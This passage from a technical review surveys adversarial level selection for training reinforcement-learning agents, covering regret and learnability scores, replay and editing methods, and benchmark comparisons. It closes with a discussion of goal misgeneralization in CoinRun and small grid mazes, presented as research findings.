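In one test, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary decides whether to reveal the answer, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. A random guess at a hidden answer has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret for a visible answer is never more than 2. Training on ordinary regret therefore concentrated on hidden answers, and the agent learned to guess at random even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi agents did as well as that agent when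 the answer was hidden, and always chose correctly when it was visible.

In another test, simulated robots had to walk forward despite disturbances to their movements. The adversary could instead choose a level where the robot had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average return on ordinary walking after training.

| Robot | Highest regret | Lowest return | ReMiDi |
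|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The ordinary methods spent most of their training on the guessing game, so their robots barely learned to walk. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce this problem, and they say it has not been a major one in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also has to know whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but a developer usually can't.

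Imperfect estimates of regret can hide the problem. If PAIRED compared average returns, it would estimate zero regret for a T-maze, because the antagonist can't tell the two mazes apart either. But PAIRED uses the antagonist's best run. If the antagonist picks a turn at random in each of four runs, it reaches the goal at least once with a probability of 15/16, so the estimated regret is about 0.88 even though neither agent can improve.

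Other scores can fail in the same way. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists two alternatives to regret in current use: learnability, and positive value loss, which is based on how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. Learnability is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time, which is how often an agent that guesses at random solves each T-maze.

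## Do agents trained on adversarially chosen levels do better than agents trained on random ones?

Agents trained on adversarially chosen levels usually do better, but the size of the advantage depends on how many random levels are solvable. They are far ahead when most random levels are impossible, but when most are solvable, the advantage is often small, and in some experiments it disappears. The advantage also depends on how levels are scored, because the most common estimates of regret tend to favour levels that the agent can already solve.

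PAIRED trains a level designer, but most methods in these comparisons generate levels at random, score each one by running the agent on it, and store the highest-scoring levels for further training.

### Storing and replaying levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random between trying a new level and replaying a stored one.
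2. For a new level, generate it at random, train the agent on it, and score it from the agent's episodes. Store it if there is room or if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring stored level.
3. For a replay, pick a stored level, train the agent on it, and update its score.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of picking a particular stored level as

(1 − ρ)·P_S + ρ·P_C.

P_S favours levels with high scores, P_C favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance between them. P_S usually depends only on a level's rank by score. In a common version it is proportional to 1/rank, so three stored levels would have probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. P_C is included because scores go out of date, since the agent may have mastered a level or forgotten how to solve it since last playing it.

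The original score was the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. On Procgen, replay alone matched the best previous return on new levels. Replay combined with the previous leading method achieved a return over 76% higher than standard training, though this figure includes the other method's contribution.

### Why less training data can help

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) changed one step, and the result is known as robust Prioritized Level Replay:

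1. For a new random level, run the agent without training it, and use the episodes only to score the level.
2. For a replayed level, train the agent and update the score as before.

Under the robust method, the agent learns from only half of its experience if half the episodes take place on new levels. This can help because the minimax regret guarantee applies to an agent that trains only on the adversary's levels, and adding random levels reduces their share of training. Suppose that a hard kind of level makes up 0.1% of random levels and 40% of replayed ones. It makes up about 20% of training under the original method and 40% under the robust one. By the earlier share-q argument, the agent keeps a habit that solves these levels only if the habit lowers returns elsewhere by less than about 0.25 under the original method, or 0.67 under the robust one.

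Random levels that are impossible or already mastered also add noise to the agent's updates without showing which actions work better. Still, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that methods that filter out such levels tend to work best in practice when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels.

### Editing stored levels

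ACCEL, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced, extends robust replay by editing the levels it has stored:

1. Partly fill the store with generated levels, often very simple ones such as empty rooms.
2. From time to time, generate another level, run the agent on it without training, and store it if its estimated regret is high enough.
3. Otherwise, replay a stored level and train the agent on it.
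4. Make small random edits to replayed levels, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. Run the agent on the edited versions without training, and store those that score high enough.

An empty room can gradually become a maze in this way.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) tested how much editing can achieve on its own. Their agents carry out instructions in a grid of rooms, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. One version of ACCEL began with a single room, one object and a one-step task, and eventually performed about as well as versions that began with complex random levels. This version needed several edits at a time. The researchers normally made 7 to 10, and performance dropped by about 15% with three and 40% with one.

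### When random levels are mostly impossible

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested whether choosing levels matters when most problems are unsolvable. They drew tasks and levels independently, so a task could require a red door in a level with no doors. Only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. Agents trained on random combinations solved almost nothing, whereas robust replay and ACCEL gradually filled their stores with solvable problems and did well.

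The researchers then limited each task to objects present in the level, which made 83.4% of combinations solvable. Random training caught up, and all the methods solved about 91.6% of the hand-made test problems. Robust replay and ACCEL gained only 1% to 3% from the change, so their earlier advantage in this setting came almost entirely from filtering out impossible problems.

### Two estimates of regret

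Replay and ACCEL usually estimate regret in one of two ways. Both estimates use v(oₜ), the agent's prediction at step t of the return it will collect from then on.

*Positive value loss* measures how far the agent exceeds its predictions. The error at a single step is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·v(oₜ₊₁) − v(oₜ),

which is positive if the step went better than the agent predicted. For an episode of T steps,

positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t)·δₖ, 0), with k running from t to the end of the episode.

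The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* replaces the best achievable return with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − v(oₜ)).

Both estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent always fails a solvable maze and correctly predicts a return of 0. Then R_max and every δₜ are 0, so both estimates are 0, even though the true regret is as large as it can be. Now suppose the agent always solves another maze for a return of about 0.9 but predicts only 0.6 because the corridors look unfamiliar. The true regret is close to 0, but the maximum Monte Carlo estimate is about 0.3.

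### Which levels do these estimates select?

Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal among obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%, and compared each estimate with the level's *learnability*, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level.

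Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as those it could learn from. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its returns poorly because it sees only part of the map.

True regret is highest on solvable levels that the agent never solves, so a good estimate of regret doesn't have to correlate with learnability. But it should fall as the agent's success rate rises, and the maximum Monte Carlo estimate rose instead.

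The table shows averages over training for the stored levels and, for comparison, for random ones. Learnability can't exceed 0.25.

| Levels | Learnability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

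The success rates come from different agents, so small differences mean little. Still, methods designed to find an agent's weaknesses had filled their stores with levels the agent almost always solved.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, chooses levels by p(1−p) directly:

1. Generate a large batch of random levels, 5,000 in the robot task, and run the agent on all of them without training.
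2. Calculate p(1−p) for each, and keep the highest-scoring 100 to 1,000 levels.
3. Train the agent on these levels for a fixed number of updates, with or without random levels mixed in.
4. Replace the kept levels with ones from a new batch, and repeat.

The researchers justify the formula, p(1 − p), as the chance of a successful episode multiplied by the room for improvement. It is also the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so it is 0 on levels where the agent always succeeds or always fails.

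Replay and ACCEL both improved when the researchers used learnability as the score, which suggests that the regret estimates had limited their performance. The researchers also tried giving the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This did worse than p(1−p) but still beat the existing methods in JaxNav, which means that much of the benefit comes from avoiding levels that the agent always or never solves.

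Solvable levels that the agent almost never solves, such as DeepMind's mazes, have learnability scores close to 0. Training on levels chosen by learnability could therefore fix those failures only if skills learned on other levels carried over.

### Testing on the worst levels

Researchers usually test agents on a small set of hand-made levels. Rutherford and colleagues argue that such sets are arbitrary and don't measure worst-case performance. They proposed this test instead:

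1. Draw 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones, drawing more until there are 10,000.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Find the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels only, and report its average success rate, which is the CVaR at level α.

The second run removes a bias that arises because some levels rank among the worst through bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solves each level half the time. With four episodes per level and no second run, its measured CVaR over the worst 25% of levels is 19% instead of 50%.

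The levels are still a random sample, so the test can miss rare failures that a dedicated search might find.

Rutherford and colleagues used four settings. The last, XLand-Minigrid, is a grid game whose rules and goals change between tasks.

| Setting | Standard test | Worst-case test | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | Learnability and exact regret best | Learnability and exact regret best | 10 |
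| JaxNav, four robots | Learnability best | Learnability best | 5 |
| Grid mazes | Most methods similar | Learnability best | 10 |
| XLand-Minigrid | Learnability best | Learnability best | 5 |

With four robots, the existing adversarial methods did no better than training on random levels. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 levels. They differed only among the worst levels, where choosing training levels by learnability helped.

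The exact-regret agent used 1 − p as its score and trained only on levels that passed a solvability check. Its strong results suggest that maximising regret is a sound aim and that poor estimates of regret are the problem. Without the check, the same score selected impossible levels and the agent did poorly.

Other researchers have since adopted learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels and cites these findings as the reason.

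### Are easier levels enough?

An adversarial method may help only because its levels are easier than random ones. Gilewicz and colleagues tested this on five simulated four-legged robots, using terrains defined by eight settings, such as slope and step height. They compared 14 training methods with five runs each, and gave every method the same number of environment steps per robot.

Two of the methods were controls that used random terrain regardless of the robot's performance. One shrank every feature to a tenth of its random value, and the other shrank each terrain by a random amount. Another method, standard in robotics, gave the robot harder terrain when it succeeded and easier terrain when it barely moved. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that none of the methods had used for training.

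| Training levels | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Random, all easy | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |
| Robust replay | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| Robust replay by learnability | 55.9 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
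| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| Robotics method | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |

Robust replay had a higher average than full-difficulty random training on all five robots. But random terrain of mixed difficulty, which requires no scoring, did better than robust replay on four of them. ACCEL did better than mixed difficulty on four, by 2.6 to 6 percentage points. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial selection, though not all of it, can therefore come from including easier levels.

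On mild random terrain, training on easy random levels did even better. The Go1 robot trained this way succeeded in 61.6% of episodes, compared with 34.9% after full-difficulty random training, 45.9% after robust replay and 53.7% after ACCEL. On the unfamiliar terrain, however, it did worse than the robot trained with ACCEL, so easy levels taught it to walk but prepared it less well for new obstacles.

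The robotics method was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test. ACCEL did so in 11, and random training at full difficulty did so in none. Choosing levels by performance clearly helped, but the most consistent method aimed for a suitable difficulty without estimating regret.

### New scores for choosing levels

Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates of regret. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network to predict what happens after each action. They calculated a level's difficulty by adding its positive value loss to a multiple of this network's average error. They reasoned that an agent can misjudge its prospects if a level behaves in ways the agent hasn't learned to predict.

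TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. After each round of training, it measures how far the difficulty scores have fallen for the levels replayed next. Every level in the round gets the same credit for that drop, so this is a rough measure of how much any one level helped.

After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate on 12 mazes not used in training was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms. Training took 13.8 hours for TRACED and 12.9 for ACCEL. TRACED after 10,000 updates also did at least as well as ACCEL after 20,000, which took ACCEL 26.6 hours.

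Mead and colleagues changed what the estimate measures. Positive value loss rises when the agent does better than it predicted, but on a hard level it is more likely to do worse. If the agent's predictions are exact and the environment isn't random, then

regret ≥ max over j of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(j−1)·rⱼ₋₁ + γ^j·v(oⱼ)] − v(o₀).

This holds because a better policy could repeat the agent's first j actions and then continue as the agent would on average. The practical score, *maximised negative advantage*, compares the agent's predicted return at the most promising moments of an episode with what followed. If an agent comes close to the goal, predicts a return of 0.8 and then gets lost, the level gets a high score.

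In ordinary mazes, this score improved both replay and ACCEL. In mazes where the agent may need a key to open a door, replay did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates. With the new score, replay came second to DEGen, the method that builds each level as the agent explores. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly in the key mazes, perhaps because a success rate depends only on how an episode ends and doesn't count finding the key as progress.

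### Scoring levels by how much the agent changes

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret. They make a trial update to the agent's neural network after it plays a level, measure how far the network's parameters moved, and then discard the update. If φ stands for the parameters and η for the step size, the score is

‖φ_new − φ_old‖² / η.

This might work because the score approximates how much a small update improves the return. If the update moves the parameters by η times the gradient of the return, the improvement is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in parameters, which equals the score. The researchers acknowledge that this is an idealisation. Noise can also raise the score, because a gradient estimated from a few episodes is longer on average than the true one.

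On 12 hand-made mazes, PACE's *interquartile mean* success rate, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best competitor, the original form of replay. Over all the results, PACE fell short of 100% by an average of 17.2 percentage points, so its ordinary average was about 83%. The worst quarter of its results, which matters most for robustness, must therefore have averaged only about 40%.

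PACE's agents solved 72.3% of mazes on a 51-by-51 grid after training on 15-by-15 ones. In Craftax, a complex survival game, PACE's interquartile mean was 0.694 (95% interval 0.532 to 0.850), compared with 0.618 (0.361 to 0.832) for robust replay. The intervals overlap so much that the difference isn't good evidence that PACE does better.

### A method with a convergence guarantee

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues designed a method that provably converges. The adversary gives each stored level θᵢ a probability yᵢ, and training seeks

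min over π of max over y of [Σᵢ yᵢ·s(π, θᵢ) + τ·H(y)],

where s is the level's score, H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, and τ is a positive constant. Entropy is highest when all levels are equally likely, so this term stops the adversary from putting all the weight on one level. For fixed scores, the best yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ). With τ = 0.4, a level with a regret of 0.9 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as one with a regret of 0.1.

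Each round takes a small step to improve the agent and a much larger step to adjust the probabilities. The researchers prove that, with a fixed set of levels and regret as the score, this method finds a policy that small changes can barely improve, though a very different policy might still have much lower regret.

The version they tested differs from the one in the proof. It uses a standard training algorithm with more complex updates, usually replaces stored levels during training, and sometimes scores them by learnability, for which there is no guarantee. They also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by favouring levels whose returns vary widely and average close to the overall mean.

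The method beat earlier ones in two of three settings. In XLand-Minigrid, it improved the success rate considerably, but only when it used learnability. In grid mazes, where exact regret can be calculated, the version that used exact regret did far better than every other method on the worst-case test. This agrees with Rutherford and colleagues' result for one robot. Exact regret is a good target when it can be calculated. Otherwise, learnability often works better than the usual estimates of regret.

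### Are the comparisons fair?

Many studies give each method the same number of agent updates, which ignores the time spent choosing levels. In Rutherford and colleagues' one-robot task, the same number of updates took 42 minutes with random training and 84 minutes with robust replay. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, 20,000 updates on random levels took 12.4 hours, less than ACCEL needed for 10,000. TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than random training did after 20,000, so its advantage holds when training times are roughly equal. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay, which makes its results in small mazes less impressive.

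Sampling for Learnability adds little time to training only if the simulator is fast. With the settings for one robot, it uses 10 million steps to choose levels for every 6.6 million steps of training, or about 2.5 times as many steps in total as random training. Because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel, this added only about four minutes to the 42 minutes of training. On a slow simulator, choosing levels could take longer than the training itself.

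Rutherford and colleagues trained their own method, Sampling for Learnability, for fewer updates in the one-robot task so that it took as long as ACCEL. They didn't do this in the four-robot task, where one run took about 25 hours for Sampling for Learnability and 18 for ACCEL, so part of their method's lead there may come from extra computation. They used only 60 runs to tune it, though, compared with 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL.

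The number of training runs also limits what the results can show. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that adaptive selection makes learning less stable because the training levels change while the agent is changing. In the four-legged robot study, one ACCEL variant had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across five runs on Go2. That gives a 95% interval of about 16 points either side of the average, which is too wide to confirm most of the differences in the table.

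The maze results for TRACED, maximised negative advantage and PACE come from only 8 to 12 test mazes, so they are evidence of transfer to those layouts but not much evidence about performance on the worst levels. Worst-case tests also support Sampling for Learnability and the method of Monette and colleagues. PACE's experiments and TRACED's main experiments don't include Sampling for Learnability, so their leads over older methods don't show that PACE or TRACED would beat it.

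## Does adversarial level selection stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

Adversarial level selection can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal, but only if the adversary can reach levels where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and the reward is correct on those levels. In experiments with small mazes, it usually worked with far fewer such levels than random training needed. It did badly when the adversary couldn't find these levels or underestimated the agent's regret on them.

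### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills on new levels but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that matched the intended goal on most or all of its training levels. Many of the agents in earlier sections failed instead because they lacked a skill, such as finding a way out of an unfamiliar layout.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, where the only reward is for a coin at the far right of the level. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. Earlier CoinRun agents had needed 16,000 training levels, far fewer than this agent had, to do as well on new levels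 as on old ones. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

Saying that this agent has the goal of reaching the end means only that this description predicts its behavior. Koch and colleagues don't assume that its neural network explicitly represents a goal. They argue that pursuing the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a more capable agent can do more harm that way.

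An agent can often reach the goal without having learned to pursue it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding obstacles better. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

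Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Their chart of failure rates separates agents that died or got stuck from agents that missed the coin and reached the end. Agents missed the coin and reached the end less often as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is a blog post presenting the same results. A reader commented there that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, and suggested that they had learned to do more than run right but weren't yet good at it.

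In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied how far the coin could move. An agent trained with coin positions spread evenly over the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Training levels therefore don't have to cover every coin position, as long as they separate the coin from the end of the level often enough.

### Why an agent learns one goal and not another

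If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues expect the agent to be more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or rewarded more often. Going right is a simple rule, whereas collecting the coin requires the agent to recognise the coin and steer towards it.

Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They changed only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its training levels. The researchers then offered the agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most went to the gem, which suggests they had learned to look for the colour. But when the choice was between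 a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line.

The likely explanation is that computers encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so a network can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on the green channel would go to a green line, and agents that relied on the red channel would prefer the gem. Either method finds the yellow line in training, so the training score doesn't show which one an agent has learned.

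### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this problem into a mathematical one. Let R be the reward function for the true goal and R̃ the one for the proxy, and let V with the superscript R or R̃ be the expected return under each. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

argmax Vᴿ̃(π;θ) ⊆ argmax Vᴿ(π;θ).

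A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return:

Vᴿ(π;θ) < max Vᴿ(π′;θ) − C, for some π in argmax Vᴿ̃(π;θ).

In the earlier example of the mouse in a maze, the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the level is distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without ever reaching the cheese. If walls cut the cheese off, every policy earns a true return of 0, so the mouse can't learn from that level to prefer cheese to corners.

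Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels during training and β the share after training, where β > α. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem concerns training for the average return. Real training stops short of the optimum, so let ε be the optimisation error, meaning how far below the best achievable average a policy may be when training ends. Returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy after training and satisfies both

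Vᴿ(π;Λ_train) ≥ max Vᴿ(π′;Λ_train) − ε

and

Vᴿ(π;Λ_deploy) < max Vᴿ(π′;Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses no return on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so by the earlier share-q argument its average training return is at most α below the best. Since α ≤ ε, training may stop with this policy. After training, it loses more than C on a share β of levels.

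The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Suppose the policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable:

max G(π;θ) ≤ min over π′ of max G(π′;θ) + ε.

Then, for any level distribution Λ over the same set of levels,

Vᴿ(π;Λ) ≥ max Vᴿ(π′;Λ) − ε.

The proof here relies on the agent seeing the whole level. A single policy can then play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so also on average over any mixture of levels.

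For example, let ε = 0.01, α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9. A mouse that always heads for the corner is at most 0.001 below the best average return in training, so it passes the first test. After training, it is more than 0.9 below the best average return. It fails the minimax regret test because the adversary needs to find only one level with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is above 0.9.

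The first theorem shows that training for the average return can produce the wrong goal, but whether it does depends on which near-optimal policies training tends to find. The second theorem rules out the wrong goal only if training succeeds, and minimax regret sets a much stricter standard for success. An agent with an error of 0.01 in average return can still fail completely on 1% of levels, but if the error in its largest regret is 0.01, it cannot fail seriously on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. The open question is therefore whether training with a real adversary can bring an agent that close to minimax regret.

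If the regret on the adversary's levels is up to δ below the true maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a distinguishing level may underestimate the largest regret by almost 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent sees only part of the level, because some regret is then unavoidable. The loss it allows grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret on the adversary's levels and that on the levels the agent meets after training. In the earlier example of the two T-shaped mazes, that difference is so large that the guarantee allows the agent to fail every ordinary maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to Beukman and colleagues' repeated rule.

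### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments, all on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls, where the agent could see the whole maze. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode, so an agent that went to an empty dish could no longer get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward of 1. Collecting every key is useful when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

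| Environment | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed for random training to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers tested α at 0, at 1, and at values from 0.00001 to 0.1, and measured the return on 256 distinguishing levels. Below the shares in the last column, agents trained on random levels did poorly on the distinguishing levels, but they did well on non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy competently. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn to navigate mazes.

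The researchers compared random training with robust replay and ACCEL, which both store high-regret levels. ACCEL also edits them. Both regret-based methods used either exact regret or an estimate, calculated as the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on the level minus the current agent's average return. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at smaller shares. Robust replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable.

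ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. Training in the two cheese environments took 200 million steps, at 128 steps per level, so random training drew about 1.6 million levels. At the smallest of these shares, α = 0.00001, only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing. ACCEL drew new levels at a similar rate, but it could store the few distinguishing levels it found and make altered copies of them. Its edits in these experiments moved walls and starting positions but never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

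### How regret estimates can go wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. An agent seldom earns a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the highest recorded return stays low and the estimated regret is too small. With this estimate, the adversary chose distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred at random. ACCEL also did worse than robust replay here, perhaps because its edits gave it more ways to fill the store with the wrong levels.

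Exact regret avoids this problem, but calculating it required a method designed for each environment. A shortest-path search was enough for the cheese mazes. For every Keys and Chests level, the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and three chests. The success of ACCEL with exact regret is therefore stronger evidence for the theory than for what a developer could achieve on a task where the best return is unknown.

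Selecting levels that minimise the agent's return, instead of levels that maximise its regret, did not work. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels stored by the return-minimising adversary were unsolvable at most values of α, compared with 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents failed on ordinary levels as well as distinguishing ones.

### Could random training catch up?

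The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to train, so random training might have done better given the same computing time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending random training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At α = 0.001, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At smaller values of α, the extended random training still did worse than most regret-based methods had done in 200 million steps. These results fit the first theorem, because longer training reduces ε, and the theorem no longer applies once ε falls below α.

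The threshold for random training also depends on how strongly the environment favours the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When they gave it one copy of each, all the methods, including random training, were somewhat robust even at small values of α. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to these environments and can't be used as safe shares for other tasks.

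The 2% result in CoinRun also shows how much the threshold varies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization there. If about a third of the failures remained, as the blog reader estimated, then 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization but did not prevent it.

To check whether agents that mostly pursued the right goal still failed in some cases, the researchers took one maze with a fixed starting point and put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with more advanced methods handled more of the positions, but some agents still did badly in certain ones.

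### When training contains no distinguishing levels

At α = 0, agents trained with robust replay or with the standard version of ACCEL in these experiments learned the proxy. Robust replay only stores levels that the generator has produced, and none of those had the cheese outside the corner. ACCEL also edits levels, but the standard version's edits never moved the cheese out of the corner.

The researchers then tried three other versions of ACCEL, all of which made 12 small edits to each level:

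- In the unrestricted version, the last edit put the cheese in a random place, or in Keys and Chests chose at random which object was scarce. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, whichever measure of regret it used, and so prevented goal misgeneralization.
- In a restricted version, the last edit made the level distinguishing with probability α and non-distinguishing otherwise. It did worse than the standard version, because editing a rare distinguishing level nearly always turned it back into an ordinary one.
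- A third version left about 35% of levels unaffected by this kind of edit, and its results fell between those of the restricted and standard versions.

The unrestricted version's success at α = 0 is weaker evidence for choosing levels by regret than it might seem, because a designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese could also make the level generator vary the cheese's position, and random training works well when distinguishing levels are common. The designer needs to know that the cheese can move, but not that the corner is a proxy. Choosing levels by regret is most useful when there are many possible edits and the designer doesn't know which ones matter.

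Regret-based methods can sometimes teach an agent the right goal even when the distinguishing levels in training are less varied than the test levels. In another Cheese in the Corner experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test levels could have it anywhere. Regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels in training, and in some cases the agent learned the right goal. Random training did poorly for every size of region, including the whole maze, probably because levels with the cheese away from the corner were rare, not because the cheese was too close to the corner in those levels.

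### When the reward is wrong on rare levels

If the reward is faulty on rare levels, choosing levels by regret can increase the fault's effect on what the agent learns. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for entering the corner in one of every 10,000 mazes, even though the cheese is elsewhere. If training mazes are chosen at random, the error has almost no influence. But a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has high regret on those faulty mazes, as measured by the faulty reward, so the adversary would select them and train the mouse to go to the corner.

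Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain on rare distinguishing levels and still encourage safe behaviour. If no such levels are available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that needs levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, but needs no reward on those levels. After ordinary training in CoinRun, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images of what it saw. A proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one image for each goal and picked the coin.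 After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two goals got the coin in 65.42%.

The researchers present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The human's choice was also easy because there were only two candidates and they looked different. On a harder task, the algorithm might not include the intended goal among its candidates, and a person might not be able to tell from a single image which one is right.

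## When the failures found are trained away, do others remain?

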